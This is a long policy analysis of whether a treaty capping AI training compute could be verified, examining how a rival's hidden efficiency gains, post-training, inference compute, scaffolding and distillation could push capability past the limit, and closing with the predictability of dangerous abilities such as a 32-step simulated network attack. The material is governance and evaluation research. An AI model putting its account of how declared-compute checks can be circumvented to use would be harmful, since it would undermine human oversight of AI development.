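| Epoch AI, Rosetta Stone | Capability of the highest-scoring models | 6 (1 to 50) | 200 (1 to 125,000) |
| Epoch AI, Rosetta Stone | Capability of the most efficient models | 9 (3 to 40) | 730 (27 to 64,000) |
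| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1,000 (8 to 125,000) |
| Scher | Smallest run to reach a score others have reached | 16 to 57 | 4,000 to 190,000 |

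## How large a hidden efficiency lead could be

The published rates describe progress that outsiders can see, at least after the fact. A rival may also have training methods or data that nobody outside knows about. Its hidden lead is the factor by which these raise its K above what the best public methods would give, so

K = (public progress since the treaty began) × (hidden lead).

If public methods improve threefold in the treaty's first year, the rival's 10^25 FLOP run breaks the treaty when its hidden lead is 33-fold or more. If they improve tenfold, a tenfold hidden lead is enough. An analyst who can't observe the lead can try to set an upper limit on it based on how many years ahead the rival might be, what its researchers could have discovered with their resources, or the theoretical minimum compute that a capability requires.

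### Years ahead and the rate of progress

If efficiency improves r-fold a year, a rival that is L years ahead of the public has an efficiency lead of r^L. One year at a threefold rate gives 3, and two years at a tenfold rate gives 100. The last column of the table shows how far ahead the rival would have to be, one year into the treaty, for K to reach 100.

| Yearly rate | Lead if 4 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 4 years ahead | Years ahead needed for a violation |
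|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.8 | 6 | 36 | 1,300 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

An analyst who doesn't know whether efficiency improves 3-fold or 10-fold a year, or whether the rival is one year ahead or two, has to allow for an efficiency lead of anywhere from 3-fold to 100-fold, because the yearly gains multiply.

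The formula also assumes that the rival is ahead on everything and keeps improving. A secret is often a single idea, which multiplies K by a fixed amount however long it stays secret. Most ideas improve efficiency only a little. But Gundlach and his co-authors put the gain from switching to transformers at 352-fold, and a rival with one secret that large would pass the treaty's limit on the first day. They found only one such invention, which is far too few to estimate the chance of another.

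### How long secret leads have lasted

Cryptography has the best-documented secret leads, because the people who held them later disclosed them. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially the method Cocks had found. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, but its lead ended when outsiders made the same discoveries, after nearly seven years for the idea and about three and a half for the method.

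Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result, stayed secret much longer. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the American encryption standard DES, and kept quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had already known of it.

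If efficiency triples each year, a developer three and a half years ahead has a 47-fold lead, which would be enough for a violation in the running example. The comparison with ciphers probably exaggerates the danger, because few people outside governments worked on them in the 1970s, while thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train models. However, the known cases include only secrets that somebody eventually revealed.

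Reasoning models suggest a much shorter lag. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 without disclosing its training method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable abilities, and published its training method. A four-month lead amounts to an efficiency advantage of only 1.4 times if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 2.2 times if it grows tenfold a year.

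But OpenAI had the method before it had a product. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which became o1. Counting from that report, the lag was at least fourteen months, which gives a lead of a factor of 3.6 or 15 at the same two rates. Releasing o1 also showed other researchers that the approach worked, which helped them find it faster. A state training a forbidden model would not give them that hint.

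Other developers may also need a long time to benefit fully from a method after it is published. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024), the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The user suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, Anthropic was about a year behind OpenAI, even though both are in San Francisco and DeepSeek had published a working method in between.

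A commercial lead erodes as researchers take what they know to new employers, people talk, documents leak, and competitors study a product's behaviour for clues. Competitors may also rediscover the same ideas independently, which is the hardest to prevent because the holder of a secret has no control over it. A state project could stop most staff from moving and might never release a product for others to study. A treaty that restricted research on better algorithms, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would, could also unintentionally make rediscovery less likely. A rival that broke this rule would keep its lead for longer because fewer people elsewhere would be looking for the same ideas.

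### What a rival's researchers could discover

Suppose all public research together multiplies efficiency by r each year, and a rival's secret research adds a fraction f of that progress, without duplicating any of it. After T years, the rival's lead is r^(f × T). A rival one third as productive as the whole public field would therefore build a threefold lead in three years if r is 3, or a tenfold lead if r is 10. To bound the lead, the analyst needs the largest value f could have, and the obvious way to find it is to count the rival's chips and researchers.

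A rival's chip count is a poor guide to how large its hidden efficiency lead could be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It uses the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many FLOP the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. These are mostly faster ways to do mathematically identical work, so they can be checked without training a whole model. The experiments behind the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250,000 of the rival's declared run.

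Barnett then found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The study counts every innovation equally, but the transformer, by far the most valuable by Gundlach's accounting, would have been possible under either limit. To rule out another innovation like it by counting research chips, an inspector would have to find every group of eight H100s.

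Discovery took more compute than these figures show. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many leave out the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model. A rival needs that later work to know which of its ideas will help at 10^25 FLOP. But researchers short of compute could stop bad experiments sooner and run good ones at a smaller size. Barnett also thinks that strict caps could push them towards methods that suit small training runs, the methods that raise K the most under a treaty like this one.

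Compute limits may matter more in future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the rival's declared run, on hardware equal to about a thousand H100s. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice hardware on that scale. However, the study covers only the pretraining of open models, so it can't show how much compute a closed laboratory needs for its own discoveries.

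Counting researchers is becoming less informative as AI systems take over parts of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes an internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. A small team may therefore now get through much more engineering than its size suggests. The test doesn't show that Anthropic's K rose 52-fold, because it measures speed on one piece of code, and faster code can perform the same number of FLOP.

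If AI systems do the research, a rival's research labour depends on its chips, and a full count of those chips might again put a ceiling on what it could discover. Setting that ceiling would require knowing how much discovery a given amount of compute can produce. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour has already about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. He concludes that some economists were wrong to expect, in the strong versions of their view, that a shortage of compute for experiments would quickly cancel any benefit from extra labour. Davidson still thinks that the shortage may slow progress later, or that many gains may appear only in larger training runs. Either would slow a rival that the treaty limits to small runs, but the size of either effect is unknown.

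### Is there a minimum in principle?

No known theorem gives a useful minimum for the compute needed to train a capable model. Physics limits how little energy an operation can take, but not how few operations a task requires. Training must set each parameter and read each token at least once, but for a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, this trivial minimum is only about 10^13 operations, a trillion times fewer than the rival declared. A ceiling on K based on it would be too high to rule anything out.

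People sometimes use the computation a human brain does in a lifetime as a more realistic reference point. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 was plausible. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP, a figure that Ajeya Cotra used in a forecast of AI progress the same year. The uncertainty about the brain's speed alone widens this to a range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

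If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person does, the rival's 10^25 FLOP run would be more than enough to reach adult human ability, since it is ten times the middle estimate. That estimate leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before a child starts learning. Nor does one person learn medicine, law and forty programming languages, as a language model does. These are good reasons to doubt that any developer will soon get an adult's abilities from 10^24 FLOP, but they don't establish the minimum compute needed. The brain doesn't establish it either, because nobody has shown that it learns with as few operations as possible.

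### What OpenAI's loss record reveals

Neither resources nor theory gives a usable bound, so an analyst would want direct evidence of what secretive developers have achieved. OpenAI released an unusual amount of this evidence in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

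The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain at METR fit a trend in which loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, explains that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

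Faster research could explain the change, especially if AI systems now do much of it. This is the most worrying explanation for a treaty, because K would then be growing much faster than the historical rates.

The explanation that gw prefers, a two-year backlog of research combined with a delayed scale-up, requires no change in the pace of research. As support, gw cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. If this explanation is right, a developer can accumulate better methods for two years while its models give outsiders almost no sign of them. At a threefold annual rate, two years of unused improvements would raise K ninefold in the first run that used them.

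The change may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the test sample is small. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model's loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its later models' loss would look too high. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden, but it wouldn't explain the fall itself.

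Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the record how K changed, because the company didn't publish the training FLOP. Suppose that loss fell by as much as a 30-fold increase in effective compute would produce. If OpenAI used 30 times as much compute, K didn't change. If it used three times as much, K rose tenfold, and if it used no more than before, K rose 30-fold. Analysts can't work out the 30-fold figure by putting OpenAI's losses into somebody else's scaling law either, because loss on OpenAI's code and loss on ordinary text are different quantities. On the curve in *Meek Models*, for example, a run of 10^25 FLOP is only 0.14 above the lowest possible loss, so a further fall of 0.156 would be impossible.

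Outsiders have the same difficulty with capability scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the sudden jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it leaves open whether the model used more compute than the trend. Under a treaty with honest declarations, the analyst would at least know the training compute, C.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

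If OpenAI's methods had suddenly improved in February 2026, one might expect its models' capability to have started rising faster too. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows a break in the trend at that time. Researchers at METR offered a possible reason in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning written before an answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have gained mostly from better pretraining in some years and mostly from better use of extra output in others, so that overall capability rose steadily.

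OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, during that period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the slope Epoch AI found in the LLaMA models, those 22 points are equivalent to about 250 times as much training compute. Some of the gap comes from o3 reasoning for longer when it answers, but the gap is still large enough to make it risky to judge a hidden lead by loss alone.

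The effect also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, a rival could improve at about half the usual pace with no change in its pretraining loss.

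### Anthropic's redacted evidence

Outside evaluators from METR got a closer look at Anthropic's efficiency in 2026, when they worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and examined internal data on benchmarks and training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions but omits most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and said it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

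Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of it. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are the closest anyone has come to an inspector's measurement of K, are redacted.

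If METR is right about training compute, K must have sped up by more than the scores did. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, and that its efficiency had been growing threefold. Its effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. Capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so for scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow 144-fold a year. Training compute still grows only fourfold, so efficiency must grow 36-fold. With METR's lower and upper figures, the same calculation gives 6-fold and about 430-fold. These numbers are very rough, and they include any gain that came from models reasoning for longer rather than from training, but they show how quickly a doubling in the pace of capability growth could make an old rate for K useless.

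nostalgebraist's account of the two companies would undercut the sum. If Anthropic in late 2025 was collecting the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had collected a year earlier, then the acceleration is partly one company catching up, and may not last. METR itself says that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. When it included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how strongly the hidden evidence favours METR's explanation over this one.

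Anthropic's reason for the redactions is weak evidence of a hidden lead, because the information could speed up competitors only if they didn't already have it. It doesn't show how large the lead is, and companies often guard information that turns out to be worth little.

Faster research doesn't automatically make hidden leads larger. If AI doubles the pace of everyone's research, a threefold yearly efficiency gain becomes ninefold, but outsiders also rediscover each secret in half the time. A rival that would have been two years ahead is only one year ahead, and its efficiency lead is ninefold either way. The lead grows when the rival's research speeds up more than the public's. This could easily happen, because developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration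 is clear only when its unreleased models are included, and that the public ones could be read as a single jump on an otherwise steady trend.

A rival with such an advantage wouldn't need a head start. If it started level with public methods on the treaty's first day and improved 36-fold a year while they improved threefold, its hidden lead would be 12-fold after one year and 144-fold after two. Its K would be 36 after one year, still within the limit, and would pass 100 less than four months later.

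## Capability gains that the declared number leaves out

A rival can also gain capability through work done after pretraining or outside the training run, and a simple total of training FLOP may include little or none of it. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took up 90–99% of a model's training compute and capability tracked it fairly reliably, according to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws around the world still relied on this link while developers were turning to other methods. Caputo also thought progress in pretraining might be stalling, but it has since sped up. For each of the other methods, the analyst has to decide whether to count more compute, which raises C, or to allow for a higher K.

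### Reinforcement learning

Developers build reasoning models by training them with reinforcement learning on many problems whose answers software can check. The models learn, for example, to correct their own mistakes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, before this training and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

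OpenAI's o1 probably gained even more per FLOP. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on competition mathematics, partly because o1 reasons for longer when it answers. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pretraining.

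Inspectors should count this compute, but counting it barely changes the estimate. If the analyst treats the extra FLOP like any other, adding 10% to a 10^25 FLOP run raises the expected score on the Epoch index by less than half a point. The analyst therefore has to include almost all of the gain in K.

The declared total would cover more of the training effort if reinforcement learning used a larger share of the compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. Even then, two runs with the same total could produce very different models, depending on how the developers split the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

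Developers also train reward models, which grade a model's attempts. Building one can require generating millions of answers, and Epoch AI points out that compute rules don't count the compute this uses. An inspector could add it to the total, since the work runs on the same chips used for training.

The gains are uneven across skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can easily check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it didn't speed up. (It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to see.)

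### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan used pairs of loss and capability scores to argue against OpenAI's proposal for shared limits tied to pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
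| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so Claude's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Within each company, scores rose by 10 to 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. At the LLaMA slope, o3's advantage is equivalent to about 20 times as much training compute. A treaty that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

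The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Kaplan was arguing for a particular conclusion. But the losses for the OpenAI models come from OpenAI, and Epoch AI's own scores, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, are close to Anthropic's.

Pachocki, by contrast, thinks that the methods developers add after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that is already there. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki also accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning can greatly improve performance without lowering perplexity. If he is right, a base model's loss might limit how much any post-training could get out of the model, which would give the analyst a ceiling. But to use that ceiling, the analyst would need to know how much capability post-training could still draw out. In mid-2024, nobody could have told from GPT-4o's loss that a model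 with almost the same loss would score 22 points higher within a year.

A ceiling based on pretraining alone would therefore fail in the running example. Suppose the drafters had defined the reference recipe as GPT-4o's kind of training, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning. A developer who added what OpenAI added between GPT-4o and o3 would have a K of about 250 without improving pretraining, and would break the treaty on its first day with a 10^25 FLOP run.

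The reference recipe has to include the best public post-training of its date, so that the analyst needs to allow only for later improvements. These can come quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and the 6.5-point gap between them corresponds to about a fivefold rise in K, though some of the gap comes from differences in how the two models compute their answers.

The declaration also has to cover both pretraining and the reinforcement learning stage that follows. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and that they could move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage.

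### More computation when the model is used

A trained model usually does better when it can use more compute on each task, either by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers from which a program picks one. In its preview of o1, OpenAI reported that the model solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and having a separate scoring model choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Neither improvement required further training of o1 itself.

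A model can often do better on a task by generating more tokens as it works, and a count of training compute can't capture this gain because the computing happens after training. Treaty drafters could partly deal with this by defining the capability limit as what the reference model can do with a fixed number of tokens per task, such as a million. Inspectors would then test the rival's model with the same number. But the rival can use far more tokens on a task it cares about. The 10,000 H100 chips that would finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in a little over three weeks could, at the same utilisation, generate about two trillion tokens a day from a model with 100 billion parameters. The real number would be lower, because generating text usually makes poorer use of a chip than training does. The number of chips the rival owns limits this kind of gain, and a training declaration doesn't include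 that number.

### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other programs. The gains vary a lot with the task. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 scored about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, without tools and about 25% with a web browser and a code interpreter. On tasks that consist mostly of using a computer, a model without tools can do very little.

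Better tools come mainly from engineers' work, so counting more FLOP wouldn't help here either. The analyst can at least test the reference model with the best tools available on the treaty's first day, so that K includes only later improvements. The rival can also improve the scaffolding long after the training run ends, so a model that was within the limit when inspectors tested it may exceed it a year later with the same declared compute.

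### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". If the developer owns the teacher, the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. An outsider usually has only the teacher's written answers to train on. DistilBERT, an early example of the first method, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If 97% counted as a match, DistilBERT's K would be about 33, the same as the gap between the central estimate and the limit in the running example.

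Developers now routinely use larger models to train smaller ones. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger model, Behemoth. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's line-up as a few base models plus various rounds of reasoning training and distillation, with the "mini" models almost as good as the larger models they came from at a fraction of the cost.

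Epoch AI lists three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student. Compute rules typically count only the student's training. They could also count the compute used to run the teacher, but this would make little difference. If the rival collects 10 billion tokens from a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token, producing them takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP at two operations per parameter, or 0.2% of the declared run.

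Most of the missing compute went into training the teacher model, and it is hard to assign to anyone. Another company may have trained the teacher years earlier and never published the figure. If the treaty counted all of that compute toward every student's total, the same run would be counted hundreds of times, and small companies that had trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would appear to have done enormous training runs.

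### The dispute over Chinese models

How much distillation contributes to a rival's K is now a diplomatic question. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that distillation forms the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and to the companies' methods, which they say include proxy services that hide where requests come from. If so, a treaty inspector couldn't rely on the American companies' customer records to find out who had learned from their models.

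The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data from American models. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) says this figure made DeepSeek a global story. A declared FLOP figure could be accurate and still mislead an analyst in the same way.

Some details of the accusation look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat the list as a precise record, but it doesn't undermine the broader claim.

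AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials complained about it at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

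Reuters found plenty of evidence of distillation in published work. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. This evidence shows that distillation is common and cheap, but not how much of the companies' progress came from it.

The analyst needs to know how the rival's K would change without a teacher, whether or not any of this was theft. If Washington is right, a developer that lost access to stronger models would become much less efficient, and K values from past Chinese models would be too high for it. If the people close to the developers are right, it would keep most of its efficiency. Distillation alone shouldn't take the rival far past its teacher. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, so if every model the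 rival can access is below the treaty's limit, distillation is less likely to take the rival over it.

### Synthetic data

A student model can still outperform its teacher on some tests. Microsoft trained phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, largely on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, mainly GPT-4o. Microsoft reported that phi-4 scored 56% on a set of hard science questions, against 51% for GPT-4o, and 80% on competition mathematics, against 75%. The 6 × P × D formula puts its training on roughly 10 trillion tokens at a little over 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the rival's declared run. Microsoft had requested data suited to teaching these subjects, and phi-4 was weaker than GPT-4o in other areas, so its general K was much lower than these two tests suggest.

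Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and regards that as an extreme case. The EU counts such compute, but the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. On a run of 10^25 FLOP, an extra quarter would add less than one point on the Epoch index. It is hard to say where training ends and research begins, because developers also use models to filter data, add worked steps to problems and, in the case of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, create whole training environments with their own tools, tasks and marking schemes.

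A treaty could avoid that question by limiting all the compute a developer uses to improve capability, whichever run it belongs to. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. A limit this broad would cover reward models, synthetic data and any teacher model the rival trained itself, but it would still miss a foreign teacher model and better scaffolding.

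The wider count also fits how leading developers now seem to use their chips. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, but would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### Counting the same gain twice

Whether an analyst should multiply a published efficiency rate by an allowance for post-training depends on how researchers measured the rate. Ho, Gundlach and their colleagues measured theirs on loss, so those rates leave out all the gains in the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. The rates based on Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone scale and on task length use the scores of finished models, so they already include much of the gain from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation. Epoch AI notes that the best scores began rising faster around the time reasoning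 models appeared.

Suppose better pretraining multiplies K by 3 each year and better post-training multiplies it by 2. After two years K is 36. An analyst who uses only the loss-based rate of 3 gets 9, because that rate leaves out post-training. An analyst who uses the capability-based rate of 6, which already includes post-training, and then multiplies by 2 each year for post-training gets 144 and wrongly accuses a compliant rival of breaking the treaty.

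OpenAI's record shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. Mowshowitz reads it as evidence that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A rate measured on loss would have been close to zero over that period. The pattern may have reversed since February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss had begun to fall much faster, but according to 机器之心, they found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch index. Multiplying the new loss trend by an old allowance for post-training could therefore greatly overstate K.

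Some rates come from capability tests but leave out the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning. Mertens and colleagues used exam scores but excluded reasoning models, and Patel and Han tested small models that had only been pretrained. An analyst who uses either rate has to add those gains separately.

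## Whether known efficiency would predict specific dangerous capabilities

If an inspector somehow learned the rival's exact K, the analyst could find the rival's general capability on the reference curve without any safety margin. But governments would sign such a treaty because they fear particular abilities, such as breaking into networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research.

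To rule out a specific dangerous ability, the analyst also needs to know X, the effective compute at which that ability appears, and to show that the rival is below it. Knowing K exactly doesn't help the analyst find X. The analyst must also assume that the ability doesn't appear at lower effective compute in the rival's models than in the models used to measure X.

### Averages and single tasks

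David Owen of Epoch AI found in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) that performance on a single task is harder to predict than average performance across many tasks. He used results from smaller models to predict the scores of models with about ten times as much training compute. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 points, though still much better than chance.

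An error of 18 percentage points matters more for a dangerous task than for an exam. If an analyst predicts that a model will break into a certain network in 2% of attempts and the true rate is 20%, the predicted chance of at least one break-in over ten independent attempts is 18%, but the true chance is 89%.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, could barely add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Loss showed no such jumps, and Wei still presented its steady improvement with compute as reliable in *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024).

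In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability to the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a whole n-digit answer right with probability roughly p^n. As p rises smoothly, p^n stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench showed up under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

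This is a convincing explanation of many of the jumps, but it is of limited help to a treaty. Smooth progress on p is a useful warning if somebody is measuring p. The danger is still all-or-nothing, because an attacker who completes most of a break-in but not all of it gains nothing.

### How a small error in effective compute grows

The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Suppose, for illustration, that a model must complete 32 steps in a row, that it fails each one 10% of the time, and that every threefold increase in effective compute halves the failure rate.

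| Effective compute | Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| 3 times | 5% | 19% | 88% |
| 9 times | 2.5% | 44% | over 99% |
| 27 times | 1.25% | 67% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, a threefold error in X has the same effect as a threefold error in the rival's effective compute, and either could turn a 3% risk per attempt into a 19% risk. Even undercounting FLOP by the 30% that the European Commission tolerates would raise the risk to 7%. Real models can notice a mistake and try another route, so the true curve will have a different shape. But the curve will tend to have a steep section for any task that needs many steps to succeed in a row, and an analyst who doesn't know where that section is can't assume a small error is harmless.

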